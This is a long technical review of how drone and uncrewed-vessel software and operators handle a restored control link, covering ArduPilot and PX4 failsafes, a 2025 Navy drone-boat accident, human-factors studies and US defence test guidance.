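ArduPilot's software for planes treats short and long outages differently. According to ArduPilot's *Plane Failsafe Function*, the aircraft usually circles after a short loss of the pilot's radio signal, which may help it pick up the signal again. If the signal returns at this stage, the aircraft goes back to its previous mode. After a longer loss, it normally flies back to its launch point and keeps doing so when the signal returns, so the pilot has to change the mode to regain control.

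A pilot may therefore regain control automatically after one outage but have to request it after another only slightly longer. The aircraft sends messages to the ground station when each stage begins and ends, but a pilot watching only the aircraft could easily misjudge which stage it is in.

ArduPilot's software for other vehicles also tends to keep the failsafe mode. A multirotor stays in it until the pilot changes mode directly, according to ArduPilot's *Failsafe*. A ground vehicle stays in it until someone changes the mode from the transmitter or the ground station. An underwater vehicle stays in its failsafe mode, and ArduPilot's *Pilot Control Failsafe* adds that if the failsafe disarmed the motors, the pilot has to arm them again.

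This is much safer than the approach of Cleanflight, an older program for hobby drones, which obeys the sticks as soon as the signal returns. Its documentation warns that the drone may already be on the ground with its motors stopped by then, and that the propellers could start turning again.

ArduPilot's rule for planes has a gap, though. If the pilot moves the mode switch during a long outage, the aircraft enters the newly selected mode when the signal returns. The switch acts like a queued command, even though no message was waiting.

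In *Expected mode after failsafe recovery?*, a thread on ArduPilot's forum, users discussed a flight in which somebody switched the transmitter to manual after the failsafe began. One user wrote that the plane changed to manual when the signal returned and that this led to a crash. The same user suggested accepting a mode change only if the radio link was working when the pilot moved the switch. A forum thread is weak evidence for the cause of a crash, but ArduPilot's documentation for planes still describes the behaviour the user wanted to change. Under the suggested rule, the pilot would have to move the switch again after the link returned, which takes a second or two and shows that the pilot still wants the change.

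ArduPilot warns that when certain very old radio receivers lose the signal, they keep sending the last roll, pitch and yaw commands and set the throttle to its minimum. The autopilot can detect the outage only if the pilot has set it to recognise that throttle value.

Newer receivers can send preset values instead, and a pilot can set ArduPilot to treat these as live commands, for example to release a parachute. ArduPilot's documentation describes how this could go wrong. An aircraft low on battery is making an emergency landing when it drops out of radio range. The receiver then sends its preset mode, which cancels the landing, and the aircraft crashes. The autopilot has no indication that the link has failed, so it cannot distinguish the stored command from a live one.

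If the pilot's controller stops transmitting, a vehicle running PX4 keeps flying on the last known stick position until a timeout, so PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* warns that the timeout must be short. After the timeout, the vehicle holds its position, or circles if it is a plane, and waits for the controller to reconnect. If the controller is still disconnected after a further delay, the vehicle carries out its chosen failsafe action, such as returning home. PX4's documentation covers a development version of the software, with some features marked for version 2.0.

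Moving the sticks during this hold does not give the pilot control, but changing the mode usually does. This prevents a lever left in the wrong place from affecting the vehicle before the pilot deliberately takes control.

PX4's documentation is less clear about what happens if the link returns after the vehicle has started for home. If a satellite navigation fault clears during the hold, the vehicle resumes its previous mode, but a return or landing that has already begun continues. The documentation does not state whether the same rule applies to a lost link. An operator can find out with PX4's *Failsafe Simulation*, a web page that runs the same code as the vehicle. The simulation keeps the "intended mode", which the pilot or ground station has commanded, separate from the failsafe that may override it. An operator whose screen showed only the intended mode could easily think that the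 vehicle was obeying it.

PX4 also has a setting that makes a vehicle switch to holding its position if it loses its controller during manual flight, as if the pilot had commanded this, with no failsafe notification. The setting is meant for operations where losing the controller is expected, such as flying several drones from one station. However, an operator who finds a drone in that mode cannot tell from the mode alone whether a colleague selected it or the controller disconnected.

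One ArduPilot setting for planes also helps when an operator can send commands but not receive data. It lets the aircraft start its failsafe when its own radio reports that the ground station is not receiving its signal, even if messages from the ground are still arriving. A Predator with this feature might have returned to its emergency mission in March 2016, but the check might have missed the problem if the console had the wrong encryption keys, as General Atomics thought likely. ArduPilot bases the check on signal strength at the ground radio, which could have been strong even though the console could not read the signal.

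### Who may send the order

If several stations can reach a vehicle, its software also has to determine which one to obey. MAVLink, the message format used by both PX4 and ArduPilot, includes a message for requesting or releasing control and another for the vehicle's reply. STANAG 4586, NATO's standard for controlling uncrewed aircraft, divides control into levels, so one station might only receive the camera's pictures while another operates the camera and a third flies the aircraft. JAUS, the Joint Architecture for Unmanned Systems, gives each controller a level of authority, and a controller with more authority can take over from one with less.

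These requests establish who is in control, but they do not show that an order is current. The station in the example had the right to control the aircraft both when it ordered the climb and when the order arrived 90 seconds later. If that right had lapsed when the link was lost, the station would have had to request control again. The aircraft could then have refused any order given before the new request, which amounts to using a session number.

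### Orders that depend on the vehicle's state

The time and numbering checks use only the message itself. Software can also check whether a command makes sense in the vehicle's current state, as PX4 does when it ignores stick input during a hold.

In *UAVs Beneath the Surface* (2022), Petrlík, Petráček and colleagues at Czech Technical University describe drones that search underground, where contact with the operator is unreliable. The team entered them in a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, where they had one hour to search tunnels, caves and underground buildings. Only one person was allowed to command the team's robots, so the drones flew themselves and accepted the operator's commands only in certain states.

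The operator mainly gave high-level guidance, such as the paper's example that somebody was last seen on the east side of the third floor. That information will probably still be useful if it arrives ten minutes late, whereas an order to turn left may be dangerous after two seconds. A designer can therefore set a longer time limit for an order that names a goal than for one that names a manoeuvre. The software came second in the competition's virtual final, and the team also flew it on real drones in the physical one. But the competition awarded points for locating objects, so the result is little evidence of how well the drones handled late commands.

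The same reasoning applies to information exchanged between vehicles. Sahu and Kumar (2026), in *Integrated Guidance and Control of a Mother-Child UAV-UGV System for Cooperative Missions*, tested a 1.8-kilogram drone that lands on a hovering 14-kilogram carrier drone. The small drone locates the carrier from position data the carrier sends by radio, without using a camera. If the data arrive late or not at all, the small drone predicts the carrier's position. This works for short gaps, but the drone abandons the approach if the data grow too old.

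The small drone had to arrive within 0.40 metres of its target. In the successful landings, it strayed by up to 0.32 metres during the final phase, which left a margin of 0.08 metres. If the carrier's predicted position drifted by 0.2 metres per second (an illustrative figure), the error would use up that margin in 0.4 seconds. Prediction can therefore cover only very short gaps at that stage.

Sahu and Kumar's system completed the whole mission in 17 of 20 outdoor trials. The trials tested many components together, including two wireless links and software that compensated for wind, so the success rate does not show how much the prediction contributed. The trials also did not require a human operator to retake control from the software.

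A person can apply a similar check, as in one procedure for delivery drones. Lamprecht's *Link Loss (LTE)*, a draft in the product documents of the drone company DroneUp, instructs the pilot to press "Pause" when a mobile network connection returns, to confirm that the aircraft is responding. The pilot then orders the aircraft to return home and confirms that order in a second window.

Pause is a sensible first command for a drone that can hover, because its effect is easy to see and sending it twice does no harm. It would be useless on a Reaper climbing away from a runway, because a Reaper cannot stop in the air.

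DroneUp's aircraft lower packages on a winch, which complicates the return of the link. After 45 seconds without contact, the aircraft heads home if the winch is locked. If the winch is unlocked, the aircraft waits another 30 seconds for the delivery to finish, commands the winch to retract, and waits 30 seconds more. If the winch is still unlocked after 105 seconds, the aircraft lets the line out and goes home.

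A pilot who regains contact after 90 seconds might therefore find the aircraft already on its way home, or still hovering while the winch pulls in the line. The draft includes an instruction to keep monitoring the aircraft's data after reconnection, but no specific check of the winch before the order to return. Unless the software prevents it, the pilot could send the aircraft home with the line still hanging.

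### The drone boat that accelerated under tow

On 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing a US Navy drone boat in Channel Islands Harbor, California, when the drone boat accelerated past it and capsized it. The support boat's captain fell into the water but was not seriously hurt. Nobody has reported a link outage, but the drone boat obeyed a command that was wrong for its situation, and checking the command's age would probably not have prevented this.

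An uncrewed vessel flipped a support boat during a Navy experiment. The Navy told DefenseScoop that, according to a preliminary investigation, the vessel had received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on" (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*). The Navy did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical malfunction had sent the command.

Other accounts go further. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) states that a human participant sent it, but the article's quotes from the Navy do not include that detail. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters in August 2025 that software failures and human error both contributed, including communication breakdowns between the boat's systems and the external autonomy software.

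The most detailed account is in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. According to a passage quoted in the Isegoria blog post *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled until the boats were* (2026), the boat was running autonomy software from the defence company L3Harris. Its engine was in neutral, and its autonomy mode was meant to stay off until it was well out to sea. A safety investigation found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that disabled the lock on autonomy mode. L3Harris said the operator did not work for the company.

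If Manson is right, a person made the mistake, but she doesn't explain how autonomy mode started. Disabling the lock should only have made the mode possible, yet she writes that it had "somehow turned on". The operator's message may have both disabled the lock and started the mode, or the software may already have been waiting for permission to start it. In the second case, an older request would have taken effect when the lock was disabled, though no one has published an account of this happening.

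Once autonomy mode was on, the software tried to keep the drone boat 80 metres from every other object. This was impossible while it was tied to the support boat, so it sped up, slowed down and swerved from side to side. The captain had no way to take control. Another towboat moved between him and the approaching drone boat while a third pulled him out of the water. The episode lasted about three minutes.

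If the operator had only just sent the message, it would have passed checks on its age, sequence number and session number. A check on the boat's state would have been more useful. The software could have refused to enter autonomy mode while another object was within 80 metres, because starting that close was unsafe under its own rule. This would have blocked the command whether an operator sent it or a malfunction caused it. Crews would need a way to override the check in a crowded harbour, where nearby boats could otherwise prevent them from using autonomy mode when they needed it.

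Disabling all remote commands during the tow would have fit less well with the Navy's plans. In a Navy notice published in April, *Increase in Small Boat Activity, around Naval Base Ventura County, Local Harbors*, Verbis (2025) had told residents that authorised personnel would control the boats remotely as they left and entered the harbours.

According to Manson, the boats later received a physical button to block accidental commands and a more prominent display of the active mode. With the button, a message from the dock alone can no longer start autonomy mode. The display could warn a towboat captain that something is wrong but would not let the captain stop the boat.

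A second accident followed in July, during another Navy test off California. Reuters reported that one drone boat stalled and, while officials were trying to fix a software fault, another hit its side and jumped over its deck. Saronic built one of the boats and BlackSea Technologies the other. In the video, the stalled boat appeared to be Saronic's, according to The Maritime Executive. Reuters' source blamed both accidents on the same mixture of software failures and human error. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit then paused a contract with L3Harris worth almost $20 million, according to two people familiar with the matter.

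The published accounts of the July collision do not mention an old or accidental command. They also do not explain why the moving boat failed to avoid the stationary one, or say whether anyone could have ordered it to stop.

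## How operators rebuild awareness after an outage

Software can reject an old or unsuitable order, but the operator still has to know which order to give. After an outage, the operator has to find out where the vehicle is, what it is doing, why it is doing it and what it will do next. Psychologists call this knowledge situation awareness. The right response depends partly on the reason for the vehicle's behaviour. An aircraft circling because its link failed can often resume its mission, but one circling because its generator failed needs to land soon.

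*C2-Related Incidents Reported by UAS Pilots* (Hobbs, Cardoza and Null, 2016) quotes a remote pilot who had to start with almost no information about the aircraft's position or activity. A colleague had set the aircraft to tolerate a loss of link for three hours while it circled under satellite control. The link then failed and was still down when the pilot arrived to take over. The pilot did not want an aircraft with "no idea where it's at or what it is doing", but eventually accepted it. A station with direct radio contact later took control.

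Recovery is easier for people who had time to prepare. *Change detection support for supervisory controllers of highly automated systems* (van der Kleij, Hueting and Schraagen, 2018) uses a four-stage framework by St. John and Smallman. People notice changes as they happen, prepare for an interruption, reorient themselves afterwards, and look for changes they missed. An outage often leaves no time for the second stage. Some pilots get a little warning from a "snowy" camera picture, according to Hobbs, but they get none when a mountain blocks the link.

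Automation slows the third stage. An operator who has left the details to the software has less to compare the new situation with. People are also poor at noticing changes on a screen, and they overestimate their ability to do so.

### When only part of the screen is current

A display can come back to life one value at a time. Suppose an aircraft flying at 40 metres per second regains its link after ten minutes. It sends its height and speed every second, but its fuel, mode and next waypoint only once a minute. Just after the link returns, the operator could see this:

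| Value | On the screen | When the aircraft measured it | True value now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 1,500 metres | 1 second ago | 1,500 metres |
| Speed | 40 metres per second | 1 second ago | 40 metres per second |
| Fuel | 30 litres | 10 minutes ago | 28 litres |
| Mode | Following the planned route | 10 minutes ago | Returning home |
| Next waypoint | 6 | 10 minutes ago | Home |

The height and speed readings keep changing, so the whole screen looks live. The operator may think the aircraft is still on its mission and mistake its heading for a fault.

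This example is invented, but working pilots have described the problem. Grindley, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding automation surprise*, found that old or incorrect data could be inconspicuous enough to hinder or even prevent a pilot from detecting a threat.

Current data can also mislead. One pilot in the NASA study explained that when an aircraft's signal is weak, a technician who powers up another aircraft nearby can interfere with it, so that the pilot sees the other aircraft's camera view. A clear picture after an outage therefore does not prove that it comes from the right vehicle. Another pilot said that a colleague sometimes swung the camera during a landing, which made a steady aircraft look as if it was turning.

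### What remote pilots told NASA

Hobbs and colleagues used the critical incident technique to collect the minor events that accident reports miss. In this technique, researchers ask people to recall particular events from their own work. Researchers used it with pilots in the 1940s and found that many "pilot errors" reflected poor cockpit design, a finding that led to standardised cockpits.

For the NASA study, 23 remote pilots met in groups of two or three. The team asked them to recall a hazardous situation or error, and a case in which someone had corrected one. They described 90 incidents, of which 17 involved aircraft under 400 pounds, 60 involved aircraft between 2,000 and 15,000 pounds, and 13 involved heavier aircraft.

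The team's bar chart ranks 12 kinds of problem by how often the pilots mentioned them, on a scale from 0 to 20 without exact figures. Link management and quality comes first, followed by controls and displays, then mode errors and other automation problems, then control transfer. Stale lost-link missions come eleventh and misleading camera views last.

Stale plans may be more common than that low ranking suggests, because pilots can recall only the problems they noticed. The landing crew in May 2017 would have had nothing to report if their picture had lasted a few more minutes.

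One incident shows how a crew can use a restored link that may not last. In Hobbs, Cardoza and Null's *Identification of Human Factors in Unmanned Aviation via Pilot Incident Reports*, a pilot describes an aircraft that descended behind high ground and lost its link. Its stored procedure turned it straight towards the mountains. The link returned as the aircraft passed a gap in the range, and the crew sent it a better emergency mission in case the link failed again. This was a sensible first command because it made the aircraft safer whether or not the link held, but the crew could give it only because they understood where the old plan was taking the aircraft.

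Trying to receive information from a vehicle can also change who controls it. A pilot preparing for a handover pointed a directional antenna at an aircraft to receive its picture. Somebody had left the station's transmitters on, so the pilot accidentally took control. An operator searching for a lost vehicle could make the same mistake.

Another pilot described a power cut that broke the links to every aircraft a site was flying. The backup supply could last 18 minutes at most and ran out before the generators were working. When a shared fault like this ends, several vehicles may need attention at once.

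Recollections like these are good evidence that something can happen, and often of how, but they cannot show how frequently it happens because nobody knows how many flights the 23 pilots made without trouble. The pilots volunteered, they described only incidents that NASA could make public, and their memories may have changed since. They gave an average of about four incidents each, so a few pilots who described many, or one badly designed control station, could have altered the ranking. The large share of medium-weight aircraft may reflect what these pilots flew.

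### Experiments with interrupted operators

Researchers can measure recovery more precisely by interrupting people during a simulation. Scott, Mercier and colleagues (2006), in *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, had nine university students supervise four simulated drones for 35 minutes. Each student had to leave six times for an adjacent room and spend about two minutes each time finding places on an online map. When they returned, they had to deal with a change in the mission.

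Some changes were simple and had one possible solution. Others required the student to know what had happened during the interruption. For example, a danger zone might lie across a drone's route with room to pass on either side. If the zone had been drifting south, it was better to pass it on the north side, but a snapshot of the current map did not show the drift.

One group had no special aid but could read past messages in a chat window, with the critical ones in red. A second group had a timeline with an icon for each event and could click an icon to see the map as it was at that moment. A third group had the same timeline and could also replay a chosen period at about ten times normal speed.

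The aids made no statistically significant difference to recovery time (*p* = 0.632). Students with an aid noticed 90 per cent of events and those without one noticed 75 per cent, but the paper presents this only as a trend. It also describes the aids as significantly improving decisions in the simple cases, although the result (*p* = 0.102) misses even the paper's lenient threshold of 0.1. For complex decisions, there was no sign of a difference in accuracy (*p* = 0.816).

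The experiment did not detect a benefit from the aids, but with only nine people divided among three conditions, it could have missed a large one. Students with a timeline tended to check both the timeline and the messages before acting, which seemed to slow them after simple changes and help them after complex ones. Several found the timeline cluttered. They relied on the icons for targets and danger zones, and used the drone-status icons mainly when the researchers later asked them to list what had happened.

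Animated replay seemed slower than jumping between events. This fits an earlier finding, cited by Scott and colleagues, that a written list of events worked better than video replay. At ten times normal speed, replaying a two-minute interruption takes 12 seconds, but replaying a half-hour outage takes three minutes.

Later research on timelines was more encouraging. *Supervisory-level interruption recovery in time-critical control tasks*, by Sasangohar, Scott and Cummings, tested an interactive timeline for a commander supervising a team of drone operators. The University of Waterloo's *Interruption Recovery Aids for Mission Control Operations* reports that people recovered faster and more accurately with the timeline. An earlier thesis on a similar tool, *Improving Interruption Recovery in Human-Supervisory Control (HSC)*, found only a positive trend in its first pilot studies.

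The experiment by van der Kleij and colleagues involved ships that use computer-controlled thrusters to hold their position. Twenty-two students monitored nine changing numbers, such as wind strength and thruster power. During each scenario, up to six numbers could begin to drift, or one could freeze to imitate a faulty sensor or display. An alarm then signaled that the student had to act. Each student worked with and without an aid that pointed out significant changes, and with and without a prolonged interruption.

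The aid helped students recover their awareness after an interruption, but it unexpectedly increased their workload when there had been no interruption. These results are a good reason to show a list of changes when the link returns and remove it once the operator has read it.

None of these experiments reproduced a link outage. The students left the room, but the computer kept receiving data and could show them everything they had missed. In a real outage, the operator usually stays at the station, thinking about the vehicle, while the station receives nothing. So the operator may remember the mission better than the students did but have no record of what happened during the outage. A replay or change list would work only if the vehicle had recorded its actions and sent the record after reconnecting.

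The participants were also students who had just learned the task. Experienced operators may recover faster, or they may be more confident in an outdated explanation.

### Taking control before understanding the situation

Grindley and colleagues, at the University of Southampton and Britain's defence laboratory, interviewed nine pilots of medium and large uncrewed aircraft, five from the Royal Air Force and four from commercial operators. Each pilot described one time they decided to intervene in automated flight and one time the system intervened or called for intervention. Only one of the 18 events was a communications failure. None ended in a crash, because the researchers had asked for events without a bad outcome.

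One analysis used the perceptual cycle model, in which past experience creates expectations, these expectations guide what people look at and do, and what people then see changes their expectations. The cycle can go wrong when the first piece of evidence fits an expectation and people stop looking for more.

Pilots talked most about what their displays showed (215 references) and about the aircraft's status (197). These counts depend partly on the interviewers' questions, so they are only a rough guide to importance. Two researchers who classified the same passages separately agreed only moderately.

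Pilots said they trusted the automation less when they did not know its status or mode, and some said they took control when they were unsure what it would do next. One said that an automatic speed or height hold can seem to do the opposite of what the pilot asked, and that "the urge is to take control until you realize what it's doing".

After an outage, a pilot who gives in to the urge to intervene could cancel a manoeuvre the aircraft needs. But intervening is sometimes right. In three of the nine events where the pilot decided to act, the aircraft had a developing fault that the software had not yet reported.

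*Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, a Southampton analysis by Lynch, Banks and colleagues, shows the danger of misunderstanding what a vehicle is doing. It examines the June 2018 crash of a Watchkeeper, a British military surveillance drone. The link had not failed, but the crew misread the aircraft's behaviour and cancelled a manoeuvre that would have kept it flying.

The Watchkeeper was landing itself in a crosswind at West Wales Airport. It touched the runway, but its landing system did not detect the contact, so the aircraft aborted the landing and began to climb for another attempt. It had also drifted off the runway. The crew saw grass in the video, and air traffic control had told them that the aircraft had touched down, so they concluded that it had landed on the grass.

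The pilot commanded an abort four seconds after the aircraft had started one automatically. Two seconds later the pilot cut the engine, and the aircraft fell from 40 feet, glided across a road and hit a tree. A display in the station showed an alert for the automatic abort, along with the climb rate and altitude, but the crew were watching the video. The camera was pointing backwards to protect its lens, and its designers had not intended it as a landing aid.

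The video showed the crew where the aircraft was, and they wrongly inferred from it what the aircraft was doing. A crew could make the same mistake when the video returns after an outage. Lynch and colleagues suggest a more prominent, audible alert, better training in how to use the video, and perhaps switching the video off during landing. Switching it off would have removed the distraction, but the crew would also have lost their own view of the drift.

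The paper applies these lessons to remotely controlled ships, whose operators will also depend on screens and cameras. A ship at 10 knots covers about 310 metres in a minute, while an aircraft at 40 metres per second covers 2,400, so a ship's operator has more time. However, a heavy ship is slow to turn or stop, so the operator has to decide earlier and loses some of that extra time. An operator supervising several ships would have to divide the rest among them. The analysis covers one accident and relies on the official investigation and four experts, so it identifies risks for ships but does not show how common they would be.

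The driver of an automated car can grip the wheel soon after a takeover alarm and still need time to work out what the surrounding traffic is doing. Similarly, a remote operator who has moved a lever or received confirmation of a command may not understand the vehicle's situation. But a driver can see the road as it is now and feel the car brake or turn, while a remote operator has only what the link delivers. The time drivers need to take over is therefore a poor estimate of the time a remote operator needs.

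### What the screen should show first

The vehicle's mode and its next action should come first, because they are quick to read and affect whether the operator should intervene. A useful message might be "Returning home after lost link. Descending in 40 seconds." The message should also state what will happen if the operator takes control now, such as "throttle will go to idle". This information has to come from the program the vehicle is running, because the station's copy of the plan could be wrong, as it was in May 2017.

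The Watchkeeper crash and the pilots' comments on trust support such a display, although none of these experiments tested one. The crew would also need time to act on it. The Reaper at Kanoya stalled so soon after its link returned that even a perfect message would probably have come too late. Nor would the display have corrected the March 2016 crew's belief that their aircraft was flying itself home, because nothing from the aircraft was reaching their screen.

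A sound could alert the crew when nobody is looking at the right display. Hobbs, in *Human Factors of Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, recommends that control stations have a unique warning sound for a lost control link. A different sound for the link's return would warn the crew that their levers may control the vehicle again. Hobbs and Null, in *The Human Challenges of Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, add that the station should keep the pilot aware of the link's strength, which would help a crew judge whether they have time to send more than one command.

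Showing the age of each value would let operators tell which values on a half-restored screen are out of date. Grindley and colleagues recommend that systems detect and report old data, though they did not test a method. The age should count from when the vehicle measured the value, just as an order's age counts from when the operator gave it.

The station could grey out a value and show its age only when it is too old to use, since dozens of running clocks would clutter the screen. Each value would need its own age limit. At 40 metres per second, a position that is ten seconds old is 400 metres out, whereas a fuel reading of the same age is still good. An age label cannot reveal a faulty sensor that sends new but incorrect readings. Four of the nine events in which the system called for intervention involved failures of air data sensors, which measure things like airspeed.

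A summary of changes should compare the vehicle's current state with the last state the operator saw. It might list changes in mode, height, fuel, faults and the stored plan, along with any command the vehicle accepted or rejected during the outage. The students complained about clutter, which is a reason to keep the summary short and let the operator open a replay if needed.

Graphs would show gradual changes better than numbers do. One pilot in the NASA study said that pitch and roll appeared only as digits, and that crews sometimes wrote them down to see the trend. A graph should leave a gap wherever data is missing. If it joins the last point before the outage to the first one afterwards, an aircraft that dived and climbed back will appear to have flown level.

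The vehicle may have to send its status and history over a poor connection, as the Tekever AR5's backup link over the English Channel shows. It should send its mode, next action and any serious faults first, then its current readings. It should send the history only when the operator asks for it or a better link is available.

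## What military test rules and published trials say about regaining control

Before fielding a vehicle, a military can break its link in a test and then restore it to see whether crews can regain control. The US Defense Department requires extensive testing of autonomous systems, but neither its directive on autonomous weapons nor its manual on testing such systems specifically requires a test of what happens when the link is restored.

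The directive is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (number 3000.09, 2023). The manual, the department's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), covers operational testing, in which a system has to perform realistic missions with its intended users. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives advice on the earlier stage, when testers look for faults in a design that engineers can still change. A companion volume, *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), covers systems that use AI.

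| Document | Force | When communications fail | When communications return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive, 25 January 2023 | Binding | Lists "communications degradation" as a possible cause of failure | No specific rule; the closest passage covers tests of changed operating states |
| Manual, 9 December 2024 | Binding | No specific rule | No specific rule; the closest passage covers users' reactions to unexpected behaviour |
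| Autonomy guidebook, September 2025 | Advice | Suggests testing network failures | Suggests testing recovery mechanisms and writing testable handover protocols |

### A directive about the use of force

The Department of Defense directive does not apply to unarmed vehicles. For weapon systems, it defines failure broadly enough to include jamming and faulty interaction between people and machines. But it defines minimising failure as reducing "unintended engagements", the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack. The Reaper crash at Kanoya involved no use of force, so it was not the kind of harm the directive is meant to reduce.

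Under an earlier department policy, if an uncrewed vehicle's link degraded or failed, a semi-autonomous weapon on board was not to select and attack any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. The 2023 directive has no such sentence, although it still defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one meant to engage only targets chosen by an operator. The earlier sentence covered only the outage, so an operator who regained the link would still have had to work out whether a target chosen before the outage was still the right one.

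The current directive comes close to a rule on stale commands. A weapon must complete an engagement within a time and area consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions. If it cannot, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input". Suppose an operator authorises an attack for the next 20 minutes, and the link fails after 5 minutes and returns after 30. The vehicle cannot obtain more input during the outage, so it should end the attack at 20 minutes. When the link returns, it should not resume the attack without a new decision from the operator.

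The operator in this example needs to see that the authorisation has lapsed. The directive requires "transparent feedback on system status" and an interface that shows which actions the operator must perform and which the system will. A pilot regaining an aircraft needs the same information. However, the directive ties these requirements to decisions about engaging targets, so a designer could meet them with a good weapons display and a poor display of the flight mode.

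### Testing states and testing the moves between them

The directive comes closest to requiring a test of the link's return in a passage on changes made after a weapon's initial operational tests. Each new or revised "operating state", a variable or set of variables that describes the system's status, must undergo further testing if the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation orders it. A change to the "state transition matrix", which describes the system's ability to move from one state to another, "may require" new operational tests of the whole system.

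A returning link usually causes a system to move from one state to another, so it matters how testers treat these moves. A system with *n* states has up to *n*(*n* − 1) possible moves. With six states there are up to 30, but a tester can visit all six states in five moves. The design may rule out many of the other 25, but some could be the moves that happen when a link returns.

The matrix also has to define each state in enough detail to determine the outcome. Whether a Reaper responds to the pilot's levers when its link returns depends on whether the pilot was flying by hand before the outage. A single state called "lost-link climb" would therefore have two possible outcomes, and the matrix wouldn't show which one applies. If the state also included the earlier mode and the position of the pilot's throttle, the combination that destroyed the aircraft at Kanoya would have its own entry.

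The directive's definition allows this level of detail but does not require it. The throttle is in the ground station, so a test team that treats the aircraft alone as "the system" would leave it out.

### What operational testers have to measure

The Department of Defense manual requires testers to evaluate how well people and machines work together. Testers must assess how often the system performs unintended tasks, how quickly it responds, and how well users can predict and interpret its actions, including when it leaves its "expected performance envelope". They must also assess how well users can "recognize and react to unexpected" behaviour.

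These measures suit a test of reacquisition. For example, a tester could restore a link, ask the pilot what the aircraft will do next, and compare the answer with what the aircraft does. But testers could also collect all of these measures without interrupting a link.

The manual distinguishes four sets of data for an AI model: one to train it, one to tune it, one to test it, and an independent set that testers keep from the developers. Withholding the independent set makes it harder for developers to build a model that does well only on the test. The manual has no comparably detailed instructions for communications failures, so how thoroughly a programme tests them depends on the people who write its test plan.

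The manual also requires test organisations to support ways of returning a fielded system to "prior versions or safer modes" if it performs badly. A vehicle that starts its emergency mission similarly switches to a safer mode. The manual does not explain how the operator should then return the system to normal operation, the step that went wrong at Kanoya.

The guidebook summarises a 2023 political declaration on military AI that 58 countries have endorsed, including the United States and the United Kingdom. Its safeguards include the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Switching a system off is useful in an emergency, but an aircraft in flight still needs a person or a system to control it.

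The manual calls for combining simulation with live testing to cover rare and dangerous conditions and to explore how a system performs when degraded. In a simulator, a team could restore a link four seconds before a stall, which would be too dangerous to try with a real aircraft. US Air Force investigators used a simulator in a similar way after the Victorville crash.

### Advice on handovers and recovery

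The Department of Defense guidebook is more useful on handovers. It advises testers to establish "clear, testable requirements" for authority, responsibility and handoff protocols between people and autonomous systems. It also recommends measures that account for an operator's stress, workload and fatigue, and warns that developers often build autonomous systems without robust logic for sharing authority with people.

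The guidebook also describes "failure path testing", in which testers deliberately create conditions that could make software fail. Examples include network failures, slow responses and race conditions, in which the result depends on which of two processes acts first. Testers then check whether the software reports the error, records it and recovers, perhaps by trying again or using a fallback. They should repeat these tests after the code changes.

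This is the guidebook's closest match to a test of link restoration, but the approach comes from software engineering and could miss the most important failure. At Kanoya the link came back within 15 seconds, but the aircraft stalled four seconds later. A tester who checked only the connection would have recorded a successful recovery. The test has to continue until the vehicle is stable and the operator has confirmed control.

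The guidebook also describes System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which examines commands rather than broken parts. Analysts list the losses that designers want to prevent and map who or what controls each part of the system. They then look for ways a command could cause harm, asking what would happen if somebody failed to give it, gave it when it was harmful, gave it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applied it for too long or too short a time.

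These questions fit reacquisition well. In March 2016, a throttle command applied for too long put a Predator into a long descent. In April 2015, a rudder input at the wrong time steered another Predator off the runway. The parts that carried the commands were working in both cases, so a search for broken components would not have identified the danger.

Much of this advice may not apply to the vehicles that need it. The guidebook excludes automatic systems without complex rules, and the automation of tasks in systems that people operate. A Reaper probably falls into the second category, because a pilot flies it and software takes over only in an outage. The department's general test policy still applies to it, but the newest advice on handovers is for more autonomous machines. The accidents suggest that human-operated vehicles with simple automation need that advice just as much.

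### Trials in which control changed hands

The guidebook summarises a case study by Bowers and Thomas (2023) that involved a transfer between a person and mission software. A team was preparing to test an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network, a program that learns its behaviour from data. The aircraft had already been through the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes, and experts also carried out an STPA before the flights.

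They found 50 additional safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes to the flight test procedures. The procedures for handing control between the human and the software were ambiguous in some cases. A manoeuvre meant to make the transfer from software to human safe "may not be so safe", and the protection meant to keep the aircraft within its limits was inadequate.

This is good evidence that mandatory checks can miss problems with a transfer of control, but weaker evidence of how common those problems are, because the guidebook does not state how many of the 50 issues involved handovers. STPA does not estimate how likely or severe a problem is, and its results depend on the experts who take part. The summary describes handover procedures and mentions no outage, so the findings apply to link restoration only insofar as it also involves a transfer of control. They also came from an analysis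 on the ground, which cannot show how pilots would have coped in the air.

Tests of autonomous vehicles could produce many more examples. The guidebook recommends "runtime assurance", in which a separate program monitors the software under test and takes over if that software behaves dangerously. One benefit it lists is that the monitor can take over quickly, and the team can then restart the software and continue testing. Each takeover and restart is a transfer of control, and the guidebook advises teams to log performance, events and anomalies throughout.

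A programme that has flown hundreds of these tests may therefore already have useful data on transfers of control. The results are probably better than they would be after an outage, because during a test flight the link is normally working, the displays are current, and the safety team expects to intervene.

The US Navy's 2025 drone-boat tests off California are known to the public mainly for two accidents. Nobody has reported a link outage in the June accident. A failure rate cannot be calculated from the two accidents without knowing how many times control passed safely between the operators and the autonomy software.

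Safety rules at test ranges may also limit what testers can learn about a link's return. When a vehicle flies far from its ground antennas, range authorities can require a rapid end to the flight if the command or telemetry link degrades past a set limit. This protects people on the ground, but it may also end a test before a lost link comes back. A range could therefore gather plenty of evidence that vehicles respond safely to losing a link and almost none about what happens afterwards.

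### Neglected, or tested in private

If a military programme publishes nothing about how its crews regain control of a vehicle, it may not have tested this, or it may have kept the results private.

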